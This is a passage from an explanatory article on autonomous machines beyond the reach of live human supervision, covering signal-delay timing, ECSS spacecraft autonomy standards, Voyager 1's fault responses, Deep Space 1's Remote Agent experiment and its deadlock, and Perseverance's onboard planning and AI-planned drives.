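# Autonomous systems where human supervision is physically impossible

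## What makes human supervision impossible, too slow or merely costly

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without step-by-step direction from a person. A person can intervene in most of them, but not in probes beyond the planets, submersibles under sea ice, drones whose radio link an enemy has jammed, or relays that cut off a damaged power line before anyone could notice the damage. The designers of such systems have to decide in advance what the machine may do alone and what it does when something goes wrong.

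On 18 October 2026, NASA's Deep Space Network picked up no signal from Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977, at a scheduled contact. The network, which has three sites of large antennas for reaching distant spacecraft, tried again a day later and also failed. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands to investigate. NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026) reports that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backup group had turned on. The onboard computers are programmed to make this switch when they detect a fault in the active thrusters. They also put the craft in a stable configuration and pause normal work, which gives engineers time to find the cause. The engineers were still looking for it at the end of the month.

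People on Earth could have done little to help, because a radio signal needed almost a day to reach the probe and almost another to return. If the team had sent a command at the first missed contact, they would have seen its effect around 20 October, when the signal came back anyway.

Voyager's thruster rule belongs to a narrow system, one that engineers build and test for stated tasks in one domain, with a fixed set of actions. A general-purpose agent accepts open-ended goals in many domains and chooses its own means. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "fully autonomous" for a system that writes and runs its own code beyond preset constraints. The lack of supervision can be used to argue for either a general-purpose agent or a narrow system. If nobody can answer a question from the edge of the solar system, the machine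 should be able to handle whatever turns up, which favors a general-purpose agent. But if nobody can correct a mistake, the builders need to know in advance how the machine will behave, and that is far easier to predict when it has a short list of actions than when the list is open-ended.

Part of the dispute is about whether AI is capable enough. In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, Tremper (2026) judged in July that AI was not yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknowns of a voyage and keep human travellers safe. That judgment applies to 2026 models, and models change quickly. But even a much more capable model would make some mistakes that nobody could correct in time.

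A system's autonomy is also separate from its generality, the range of tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents for both on separate scales from 0 to 5. It gives a Waymo driverless car 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to software tools, 3 for both. These ratings are judgements and cover only four systems, but the Waymo rating shows that a machine can need very little human direction even if all it does is drive.

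### The timing test

Live supervision means that a person sees what a system is doing and can change it before the action takes effect. For a given hazard, it is possible only if

**detection time + 2d/v + human decision time ≤ time until harm**

Detection time runs from the start of the hazard until the machine's sensors register it. The data then travel the distance *d* at the signal speed *v*, a person decides, and the command travels back. The round-trip delay, 2*d*/*v*, covers both trips but not the person's decision time. The right-hand side runs from the start of the hazard until nothing can prevent the harm. If a vehicle needs five seconds to brake, the right-hand side is five seconds shorter than it would be if the vehicle could stop instantly.

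| Where the machine is | Distance | Signal | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | radio | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Mars, nearest | 55 million km | radio | 3.1 min | 6.1 min |
| Mars, farthest | 401 million km | radio | 22.3 min | 44.6 min |
| Saturn | 1.2 to 1.65 billion km | radio | 67 to 92 min | 2.2 to 3.1 h |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 25.9 billion km | radio | 24 h | 48 h |
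| In water, 1 km away | 1 km | sound | 0.7 s | 1.3 s |
| In water, 10 km away | 10 km | sound | 6.7 s | 13.3 s |

Radio travels at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and sound in water at about 1,500 metres per second. The two Mars distances come from the reference page *Mars Internet*; NASA gives the larger as 250 million miles, which is the same within rounding. Other publications use slightly different ranges; *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars*, a NASA paper, gives 14 to 40 minutes for the round trip. Voyager 1 has now passed one light-day, the distance light covers in 24 hours. Greenwood (2026), in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance*, reports that NASA calculated the crossing time as 5:16 a.m. US Eastern time on 18 November 2026.

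A rover moving at 5 centimetres per second would reach a crater edge 10 metres ahead in 200 seconds. If its cameras and software take 5 seconds to register the edge and a driver on Earth takes 60 seconds to choose a response, the total delay on the Moon, including the signal's round trip, is about 68 seconds. The driver can stop the rover with about two minutes to spare. On Mars, the total delay is about 430 seconds when the planet is nearest Earth and about 2,740 seconds when it is farthest, so the rover would go over the edge before the command arrived.

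Humans can still supervise a rover on Mars despite the communication delay, because it can stop every few metres and wait for instructions. A parked rover won't drive over an edge, so its drivers can take as long as they like to respond, though stopping so often makes the rover slow. A lander falling towards the surface cannot stop and wait. Delay makes supervision impossible only when a hazard could cause harm before a human can respond, and designers have some control over which hazards those are.

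ECSS, a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national space agencies and industry associations, publishes common standards for European space projects. Under its *Space segment operability* (2025), no situation in flight may require the ground team to react in less than a minimum number of hours, set by each mission. Designers choose this human response time first, then build a spacecraft that can survive that long without intervention.

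The signal delay is at least 2*d*/*v*, and usually longer because signals rarely take the straight path. Davis (2015) describes how the astronaut Andreas Mogensen, aboard the International Space Station, operated a rover in the Netherlands. The station orbits only a few hundred kilometres up, so a direct signal would be delayed by some thousandths of a second. The actual delay was half a second, because the data went across the Atlantic to Houston, on to a ground station in New Mexico, and up through a relay satellite. Human decision time varies even more. A person reacts to a simple signal in about a fifth of a second, whereas precision work with the Curiosity rover on Mars can take the ground team days to plan and execute. Davis attributes this only partly to the radio delay. Much of the wait occurs because people choose to make these decisions carefully.

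### A missing link under ice

Seawater absorbs radio waves within a short distance, so people mostly use sound to communicate with submerged vehicles. Sound in water travels about 200,000 times slower than radio waves, so it takes about as long to reach a vehicle two kilometres away as a radio signal takes to reach the Moon. At ten kilometres, the round trip takes 13 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers 20 metres. A supervisor could tolerate that delay for most hazards.

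A vehicle under ice may have no communication link. Sound fades and scatters with distance, and no message gets through beyond the range of the acoustic equipment. In open water the vehicle could surface and use a satellite, but under ice it must first reach a hole or the edge. The left-hand side of the test must also include the wait for the next contact window, a period when a link can carry data or commands. On a one-day run under ice, that wait can be most of a day, so a few seconds of acoustic delay hardly matter.

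Spacecraft have the same problem when the Sun comes between them and Earth. This solar conjunction blocks communication with Mars for about two weeks. ECSS recommends that a deep-space craft be able to survive alone in its safest mode for at least the longest conjunction plus ten days. For a Mars mission, that is about 24 days, some 800 times the longest round-trip signal delay.

### Four situations that people call impossible

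With Voyager 1, a descending lander or a vehicle deep under ice, either there is no communication link or the delay is too long for a person to respond to a hazard in time. More staff on Earth would not help, because only a nearer supervisor or a hazard that develops more slowly would solve the problem.

Sometimes **a link exists, but events move faster than people can respond**. The test fails even when *d* is zero and the supervisor is standing next to the machine. Protective relays on power grids must act within fractions of a second, and in 2003 the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. Better communications would not help in these cases because the delay comes from the human response.

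A military drone may have a good link until an adversary cuts it. The drone easily passes the timing test on a quiet day, but the link's average availability is little help in predicting whether supervision will be possible during an attack, because the enemy chooses when to cut the link and will tend to choose the worst moment. Losing a link that someone else can cut is also a poor reason to expand what a machine may do, because an enemy could then trigger the wider permissions by jamming the radio.

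Finally, for some machines **supervision is possible but expensive**. Waymo cars carry passengers through cities that have mobile networks, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the cars can ask remote staff for help in unusual cases. The company could, in principle, hire one person to watch each car all the time, but that would defeat much of the purpose of building a driverless car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe this as a general tradeoff, in which autonomy saves human effort only by making outside direction or oversight rarer or weaker.

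People often describe supervision that is merely expensive as if no link were possible, and not always to mislead, because physical and financial limits are hard to separate in a single machine. Davis points out that a person in orbit around Mars could in theory operate the Curiosity rover in near-real time, without the light delay from Earth. The *d* in the formula is the distance to the supervisor, who need not be on Earth. No agency is going to send a crew to Mars orbit just to steer one rover, but the reason is cost, and it is a good one. The factors that ECSS tells designers to weigh when they plan onboard autonomy also mix physics and cost. They include how long an interruption the mission can accept and how much ground-station coverage to expect, both of which depend partly on the budget. ECSS acknowledges this in its introduction, where it writes that a craft that is easier to operate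 may cost more to develop but will certainly cost less to run.

Another, less innocent reason for calling supervision impossible is that a company then does not have to defend its staffing. A physical limit such as the speed of light leaves nothing to debate, whereas a company that cites cost can be asked how much it saves and who bears the added risk. Anyone can check the claim against the timing test by asking whether a closer person, another relay, more staff or slower operation would bring the left-hand side back below the right. If one of these would, and the obstacle is money, then supervision is costly rather than impossible. It may still cost too much to be worth having, but somebody made that judgement and can be asked to explain it.

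### Control before, during and after the action

People who cannot supervise a machine in real time can still control it beforehand, through design, testing, limits and detailed plans, and afterwards, at the next contact window.

Mars rover drivers exercise most of their control before the rover moves. Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* describes the meetings and repeated checks between the scientists' choice of a target and the drive. Heather Justice, who drives the Perseverance rover, says the drivers have to work out whether they can reach the target safely and, if so, how. Rejecting a drive at that stage is as effective as stopping the rover mid-drive, provided the drivers have foreseen the danger.

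Voyager 1 is about the slowest case of control after the action. On 14 November 2026, less than four weeks after the thruster episode, the team noticed that the probe had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). The radio carrier still arrived, but nothing was encoded in it. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told reporters that any diagnosis takes two days and that "we can't do anything fast" (Foust, 2026, *Light-day journey*). Tangermann (2026), in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, describes a similar fault in November 2023, which engineers traced to an onboard computer and had fully repaired by June 2024. They were still working on the new fault on 27 November 2026.

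A seven-month repair is slow, but it is still supervision, and NASA pays 5 to 7 million dollars a year to keep the Voyagers running. This supervision works only if the craft survives until people can act and the link comes back. The October fault endangered the link, because the thrusters keep the antenna pointed at Earth. If the probe drifts far enough, engineers lose the link they need to fix it. An onboard rule has to handle that kind of hazard.

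ECSS requires spacecraft to be designed so that ground staff can exercise control after an autonomous action, without having to be watching when a fault occurs. Ground staff must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and in normal operation a function they have switched off stays off until they switch it back on. The spacecraft must report what its autonomous functions have done, including the data that led to each fault response. When it has put itself into safe mode, it stays there until ground staff direct the recovery.

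These arrangements cannot undo harm. A command sent the next day can restart an instrument, but it cannot restore a crashed lander or revive a dead bystander. The more of a machine's possible errors are irreversible, the more people must rely on control before it acts, and the less a good link the next day helps.

### Authority, envelope and fallback

Three terms describe what people set in advance. A system's **authority** is the set of actions it is both permitted and able to take without asking. Its **operating envelope** is the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Its **fallback state** is a simple, survivable condition that it enters when it cannot continue, called safe mode on spacecraft. ECSS defines safe mode as a state that the craft can hold unaided for significantly longer than the ground team takes to react, and in which it keeps communication open so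 that the team can carry out the recovery.

A spacecraft's authority to act alone can be narrow even in an emergency. ECSS does not let a single unit or subsystem switch itself over to a spare that may already have failed, because control could then pass back and forth endlessly between two faulty units. Only a response at the level of the whole craft, such as a restart, may bring a suspect part back into use. The standard also forbids a fault response based on a single sensor reading. These small restrictions are meant to keep the craft from making a fault worse when it can't consult anyone.

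For routine operations ECSS distinguishes four levels of onboard autonomy.

| Level | What happens on board | What people on the ground decide |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Little beyond stored commands for safety | Each routine action, in real time |
| E2 | The craft runs a stored schedule | The actions and their times |
| E3 | Events on board trigger procedures | The procedures and their triggers |
| E4 | The craft re-plans to meet goals | The goals |

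The right-hand column shows that as the levels rise, people stop choosing when actions happen, then their sequence, and at E4 the plan itself. They still choose the goals, and the planner works only with the instruments and manoeuvres of one spacecraft, so an E4 craft is still a narrow system by the definition above. The levels do not cover emergencies, which ECSS treats under separate rules for fault management. A craft that follows a fixed timetable on ordinary days, at E2, may still switch thrusters without human help when they fail.

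### Five questions for any machine out of reach

The word "autonomous" covers both Voyager's thruster rule and a drone that picks its own target, so it does not say much about either. Five questions say more:

1. What blocks live supervision?
2. For how long?
3. What authority does the machine have in the meantime?
4. What is its fallback state?
5. Who is harmed if it errs?

In October 2026, distance made it impossible to supervise Voyager 1 for at least the 48 hours a signal needed for a round trip. The spacecraft had authority to switch to backup thrusters and to suspend its normal work. Its fallback was a stable configuration in which it could wait for engineers. An error could have left NASA without the spacecraft and scientists without a source of data that no other probe can replace, but it could not have injured anyone.

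That last answer explains much of the freedom engineers have had with deep-space probes, but it does not carry over to other machines. A drone that loses its link flies above people who never agreed to the risk, and a relay that trips wrongly can black out a hospital. Both may fail the timing test as clearly as Voyager does, but the length of the delay, whether a few milliseconds or two days, does not show how much harm the machine could do before a person can stop it.

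## Deep Space 1, the first spacecraft run by a planning program

In May 1999, NASA tested a program called Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched seven months earlier to try out 12 new technologies. Remote Agent was far more flexible than Voyager's thruster rule, which ties one kind of fault to one response. Operators gave it a few goals, and it worked out which commands to send to the spacecraft and when, which is level E4 on the ECSS scale. SpaceDaily's *HAL Lives In Deep Space* (1999), a reposted statement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), announced that AI software was in primary command of a spacecraft for the first time. However, the program ran only selected subsystems, and for only 35 hours.

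Operators normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* (Freed, Bonasso and colleagues) gives the example of a command to turn a thruster on and another to turn it off 2.3 seconds later. If the craft is not in the state its operators predicted, it abandons the list and does almost nothing until a new one arrives from Earth. A program that works from goals can correct for the difference, or skip the thruster firing if the craft already points the right way.

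### From a goal to a command

Remote Agent's two goals for the test were to spend an hour a day working out the craft's course from pictures of asteroids and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000). Three pieces of software turned these goals into actions.

The **planner-scheduler** produced a timetable of tasks using a model of the spacecraft, which contained rules such as "do not take pictures while the engine is thrusting" and figures such as the 2,416 watts that thrusting used. Starting from the goals and the craft's current state, it added tasks and constraints until the plan was complete. When it found a contradiction, it went back and tried another choice. For the navigation goal, it queried the craft's navigation software for suitable asteroids, scheduled the pictures, and added the turns needed to point the camera.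 Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

The **executive** carried out the plan. It broke the task "take navigation images" into individual camera commands and kept the camera on throughout. The plan gave ranges of times instead of exact moments, which gave the executive some flexibility if a step ran late.

The third part, **Livingstone**, diagnosed faults. When the executive sent a command to switch on the camera, Livingstone used its own model to predict what the switch sensor and the current sensor should read. If the readings differed, it searched for the combination of working and failed components most likely to explain them. For example, a switch sensor that reads "off" while current flows to the camera has probably failed. Livingstone then looked for the simplest repair, such as repeating the command or resetting a device, and the executive tried it while the plan stayed in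 force.

If every repair failed, the executive discarded the plan, put the craft into a standby state and requested a new plan that took the damage into account. The operations team triggered this response on the first day by feeding in false readings that made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), the program tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a second plan that left it on and allowed for the extra power. The new plan kept the navigation goal, and the craft went on to photograph all its target asteroids.

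Remote Agent's search methods were general enough to use on other spacecraft, but its models described only Deep Space 1, so it was still a narrow system.

### A shrinking trial

Freed and colleagues write that Remote Agent was originally meant to have full control of the spacecraft for the whole mission. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) describes a design in which the craft would carry a list of all its normal goals from launch, and Remote Agent would plan about two weeks at a time.

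In March 1997, the project overhauled its flight software and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. Two years later it cut the trial to two days, with no more than 12 hours of thrust, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The project also barred the program from switching the camera off, over temperature concerns, and the team enforced this by leaving the simulated stuck switch in place for the whole two-day test. An unrelated fault on 6 May put the craft into safe mode and left only one of the three weeks set aside for the experiment. The project skipped a gentler 12-hour trial and went straight to the two-day test.

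Remote Agent could control the ion engine, the camera, navigation, the craft's orientation and some power switches. It could turn the craft only in ways that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. A single command from the ground or from the ordinary onboard fault-protection software would disable it completely. Engineers set Remote Agent to react to faults slightly earlier than the fault-protection software. If Remote Agent did not resolve a fault quickly enough, the fault-protection software would shut it down and handle the fault itself. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, say that this tight control helped persuade the project that operators could easily take the spacecraft back.

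The team could not test every situation. It ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic ground testbeds, so it kept the realistic hardware mainly for the expected course of events and ran hundreds of variations on faster, cruder simulators. Developers and testers filed 580 problem reports in two years. As the flight approached, a review board became reluctant to approve fixes because each one changed software that had already passed its tests, and it rejected six of the last ten change requests. The team also calculated that the planner would fail to find a plan in time at about 0.5% of the moments when it might have to replan, and prepared a procedure for that case.

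### The engine that stayed on

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May, and confirmation reached the ground at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The probe was about 120 million km away, so a signal took over 13 minutes to make the round trip. The first plan caused some alarm because the planner's search took a different path from the one seen in ground tests. The cause was a harmless difference between the file of asteroids on board and the copy on Earth. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort matched the objections of autonomy's critics.

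The program then dealt with the stuck camera, took its pictures and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that the program had not commanded the engine to shut down as planned. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), another reposted JPL statement, reports that parts of Remote Agent were still running but the component that issued commands had stopped.

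Livingstone could not diagnose the problem because its models covered the spacecraft's hardware and not Remote Agent's own code. The spacecraft was in no danger, so the team left Remote Agent running and sent commands to find out its state. At 4:10 p.m. they sent the command that ended the experiment. A backup command stopped the engine. According to Rayman, Remote Agent had issued that command when it turned the engine on.

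People therefore supervised this test throughout, though they responded slowly. The Remote Agent team watched the data around the clock, except when the craft turned away to take pictures and lost contact. Just over nine hours passed between the first sign of trouble and the command to stop, and a radio round trip accounted for less than 14 minutes of that. The team could spend the rest on diagnosis because too much gentle thrust would at worst have put the probe off course, which navigators could probably have corrected later. During a landing, the same bug would have left no time for diagnosis.

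The radio delay did not make onboard planning necessary for this trial either, since the planner took several times longer to make a plan than a signal took to travel to Earth and back. There were two good reasons for onboard planning, but both concerned cost. Human work was the slow part of the usual method, and Nayak said in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that a ground team would have needed days to produce a new plan. Rayman also hoped that such software would free up antenna time on the Deep Space Network, so that NASA could fly more probes without spending more.

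### Two processes, each waiting for the other

By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had traced the failure to a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes running at once take their steps in a certain order. It caused a deadlock, in which each process waits for the other and neither can continue.

A simplified version has two processes, A and B, which take turns by sending each other signals. Each one repeats these steps:

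1. Check whether a new signal has arrived since the last check.
2. If none has, sleep until the next signal.
3. Record that the signal has arrived.
4. Send a signal to the other process.

A signal wakes a process only if it is already asleep. Usually this works, but A can be interrupted between steps 1 and 2:

| Moment | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks and finds no new signal | Is still working |
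| 2 | Is about to sleep | Sends A a signal, which wakes nothing |
| 3 | Is about to sleep | Checks, finds no new signal and goes to sleep |
| 4 | Goes to sleep, relying on its earlier check | Is asleep |

Both processes now sleep until the other sends a signal, so neither ever wakes. B's signal had no effect because it came after A's check but before A fell asleep. The signal would have worked if it had come slightly earlier or later. Remote Agent's programmers had left out the critical section that would have prevented this. A critical section is a stretch of code that other processes cannot interrupt, so if it contains both the check and the step of going to sleep, no signal can arrive between them.

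The gap is tiny, which is why testing missed the bug. According to JPL's account, about 3,000 ground runs produced no deadlock. Even if each run had been an independent trial under flight conditions, that record would show with 95% confidence only that the bug causes a deadlock in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs. Conditions on the ground also differed from those in flight, and small differences in the operating system or in the other tasks running on a computer can change the order in which processes take their steps.

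### A warning from two years earlier

NASA researchers had already found this kind of error in Remote Agent. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how they examined part of the executive in April and May 1997 by model checking, an automatic search through all the states of a model of a program. They spent some 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and the search then took seconds. It found five errors. The abstract calls them concurrency errors, but the paper's fuller account describes the fifth as only a harmless inefficiency. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found these errors.

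One of the five errors had the same structure as the later deadlock. A process checked for changes, found none, and could miss a change that came just before it went to sleep. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section to prevent this. The error that stopped Remote Agent in flight was in a sibling module that programmers wrote after the 1997 check ended. Nobody extended the check to the new code, because the check was meant to evaluate the method and the group had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole program.

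After the failure, the group obtained the executive's source code on Friday 21 May and challenged itself to find the bug, without being told where it was, before the flight team returned on Monday. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, others built a model from them, and by Sunday the model checker had reported the deadlock. The group's prior knowledge weakens the result as evidence for the method. They knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997 before they ran the checker. Still, the checker confirmed their suspicion by finding a specific sequence of steps that led to the deadlock, which thousands of runs on the ground had not produced.

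### The second run

The flight team quickly wrote a fix for the bug, but the project would not send it to the spacecraft because there had been too little time to test it. The team designed and tested a new six-hour experiment in about ten hours overnight, and the project ran it on Friday 21 May with the bug still in place. The bug was unlikely to recur in so short a run, and the team had a procedure ready in case it did.

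This time the operators simulated three faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, correctly traced a faulty reading to the sensor rather than the device it measured, and switched to another way of controlling the craft's orientation when a thruster appeared stuck shut. There was also an unplanned fault. A message confirming one of the ion engine's start-up steps never reached the program, so it stopped the start-up and continued with the rest of its plan. From then on, its record of the engine's state was wrong. Rayman reported that the engine had behaved correctly, and the mismatch did no harm. When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report in 2000, they still did not know why the message had gone missing.

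JPL announced that the two runs together had met all of the experiment's objectives, with about 70% met in the first. The objectives were abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board, replanning after a failure and diagnosing a fault. Meeting them all shows that the program could do these things in flight, but is weak evidence of how often it would fail over a mission of several years. The executive locked up within its first day, which is a reason to doubt the program's reliability over that long a period.

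### What later missions adopted

Bernard and colleagues argued that Remote Agent posed the same kind of risk as ordinary flight software. The deadlock partly supports this view, since it came from a conventional programming mistake and not from a bad plan. But a program that plans, acts and diagnoses at the same time needs many processes that exchange messages, and Freed and colleagues point out that this design makes such mistakes more likely.

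Deep Space 1 did not persuade most mission managers to adopt autonomy. Frost's *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (2011) recalls that specialists had expected the autonomy shown on the mission to spread widely and soon, but adoption was relatively slow. NASA allowed a later planning system, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, onto the satellite Earth Observing 1 only after the satellite had completed its main mission. Freed and colleagues suggest that the best source of trust in complex software may be a long record of use. New planning software cannot build that record if managers require one before letting it fly.

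Spacecraft did become more autonomous in the meantime, mostly one function at a time. A JPL presentation (Chung, 2023) lists separate systems for navigating in deep space, landing on Mars, driving a rover and choosing science targets. It lists only three examples of autonomy for a whole spacecraft or rover: Remote Agent, the experiment on Earth Observing 1, and the Perseverance rover's onboard planner.

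## Perseverance and the division of work between Mars and Earth

The NASA rover Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. For more than two years it followed schedules that people set on Earth. On 5 October 2023 it began using the Onboard Planner, a program that adjusts the schedule on the spot. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover has spent significantly less time idle since then.

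Remote Agent ran parts of Deep Space 1 for 35 hours, whereas Perseverance's Onboard Planner has been in daily use for about three years. The planner still makes only some of the decisions. Separate programs steer the rover, work out its position and pick some of the rocks it studies, and people decide the rest.

### One Martian day

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives an example in which new instructions arrive at about 10 a.m. local time. The rover first does some science where it stands, such as firing its laser at rocks to find out what they are made of. It then drives, photographs its new surroundings and sends data to an orbiter in the afternoon. After more observations, it sleeps for much of the night and wakes for further radio passes.

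The instructions cover one or more sols, and operators take 6.5 hours on average to prepare them, according to Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*. The work divides roughly like this:

| Decision | People on Earth | The rover |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Waypoints and areas to avoid | The path between waypoints |
| Science | The activities and their content | Some of the laser's targets |
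| Timing | Priorities, required order, earliest and latest times | Exact start times |
| Energy | The lowest permitted battery charge | When to heat parts, sleep and wake |
| Radio contact | The times of all passes | Nothing |

The mission still depends on people on Earth. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, operations stopped for twelve days, as Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge*.

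### Driving between waypoints

AutoNav, the rover's self-driving system, photographs the ground as it drives, builds a 3D map of the hazards and plots a course to the next waypoint. Drivers on Earth usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Because wheels slip in sand, a related program, visual odometry, compares successive pictures to measure how far the rover has moved.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that the rover had driven 45 kilometres by October 2026, more than 90% of it with AutoNav evaluating the terrain. The share was about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

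The 90% figure probably overstates how much of the steering the rover did. Maimone and colleagues also put autonomous driving above 90%, but they break down the distance driven up to December 2025 by driving mode. The rover was free to steer around hazards for 75% of that distance. For another 23%, it followed the path sent from Earth exactly, regardless of what its cameras detected. The 90% figure seems to include drives on which the rover mapped the ground but could not choose its own path.

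Terrain and cautious settings both limit where AutoNav can drive. When Perseverance landed, the settings ruled out slopes steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers based that limit on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. It hardly mattered on the crater floor, but from 20 March to 24 May 2024, steeper slopes and denser rocks made AutoNav unusable. A team at JPL then revised the settings and software, using simulations to check changes such as a higher tilt limit. On its way up the crater rim, Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees under autonomous navigation.

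Bland ground is also a problem, because visual odometry needs features to track. It has succeeded 99.83% of the time, but 42% of its failures came on a single 75-metre stretch in late 2024. The failures halted two drives. For the next drive, drivers switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They had reason to think this was safe, because the ground was firm and the rover is designed to free itself even after its wheels have spun through 20 metres without moving it forward.

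In both cases people on Earth gave the rover more authority, and they could take days or months to do so because a halted rover is safe. AutoNav cannot relax its own limits when it gets stuck. Glare in the cameras also forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon if it is heading towards the Sun.

### Finding its place on the map

Visual odometry measures each movement from where the last one ended, so small errors add up and its estimate of the rover's position becomes less certain the farther the rover drives. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* explains that people corrected this by locating the rover on a map, which took a full cycle of communication between Mars and Earth.

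A program called Mars Global Localization now lets Perseverance work out its position itself. It takes five pairs of pictures of the surroundings, converts them into a view from above and searches for the matching spot on a map made from orbit. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, the rover ran the whole procedure for the first time and updated its own position.

The matching runs on a commercial processor that NASA added to communicate with the helicopter Ingenuity. This chip is over 20 times faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory lacks their radiation protection. Engineers found at least 46 memory cells that could not store data reliably. They blocked off the affected parts of the memory and had the rover repeat the calculation until two answers agreed, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed with a memory error, and the rover accepted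 the position only after the next two attempts gave identical results.

Requiring two runs to agree protects against random memory errors, but it would not reveal a mistake in the map, which would affect both runs in the same way. The rover also needs people to send it a map of the right area beforehand.

### Two routes planned by Claude

AutoNav cannot see far enough ahead to plan a whole route, and for 28 years human drivers chose the waypoints for NASA's Mars rovers. In December 2025, JPL tried giving that job to Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. Claude ran on Earth, and the rover received only the finished commands.

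JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model analysed orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model, Claude, data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

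The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of readings the real rover would send to Earth. They also reviewed the route themselves and changed a small part of it. Ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route into shorter segments there.

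Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's announcement describes the route as planned without input from human route planners, which is a slight overstatement given the change at the corridor. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve planning time, but Anthropic has an interest in that estimate, and two drives are too few to test it.

Claude saved human work, but the communication delay was not the reason for using it, since the waypoints had to be ready before the drive whoever chose them. The engineers could inspect the waypoints for as long as they wished and reject any mistakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general model can help to plan a drive, but it provides little evidence of how such a model would behave with direct control of a rover.

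### Choosing rocks for the laser

After the rover drives, scientists have to wait for pictures before they can choose a rock to study. In the meantime, a program called AEGIS looks for rocks in a picture of the new surroundings, ranks them by properties that scientists have specified in advance, such as size or brightness, and aims the laser instrument at the best match. It cannot drive the rover closer to a rock or use the drill, and it may pass over an interesting rock that does not fit the scientists' description. A poor choice wastes a little time and energy, and scientists can pick another target the next day.

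AEGIS reached Mars long before the Onboard Planner. According to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, engineers proposed AEGIS and an onboard scheduler for Spirit and Opportunity in 2007. NASA approved AEGIS, which went into use in 2010, but rejected the scheduler. Engineers considered a scheduler again for the Curiosity rover but left it out.

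### A timetable that can change

Without a scheduler, operators had to give every activity a fixed start time. They could not predict exactly how long a drive or a motor warm-up would take, so they allowed extra time. If they allowed too little, an activity could overrun and cancel the next one, along with everything that depended on it. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that in several of Curiosity's science campaigns, activities finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake until the next start time, using more power than its generator supplied.

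With the Onboard Planner, operators send a list of activities instead of a timetable. Each has a priority, a range of permitted start times, and estimates of the time and energy it needs. Operators can also make one activity depend on another. The planner builds its schedule as follows:

1. Take the activity with the highest priority.
2. Find the permitted times that satisfy its dependencies and leave enough power and battery charge.
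3. Check that the rover can be awake then and can heat the necessary parts beforehand.
4. If a time fits, place the activity there. If none does, leave it out.
5. Go on to the activity with the next highest priority, without moving anything already placed.

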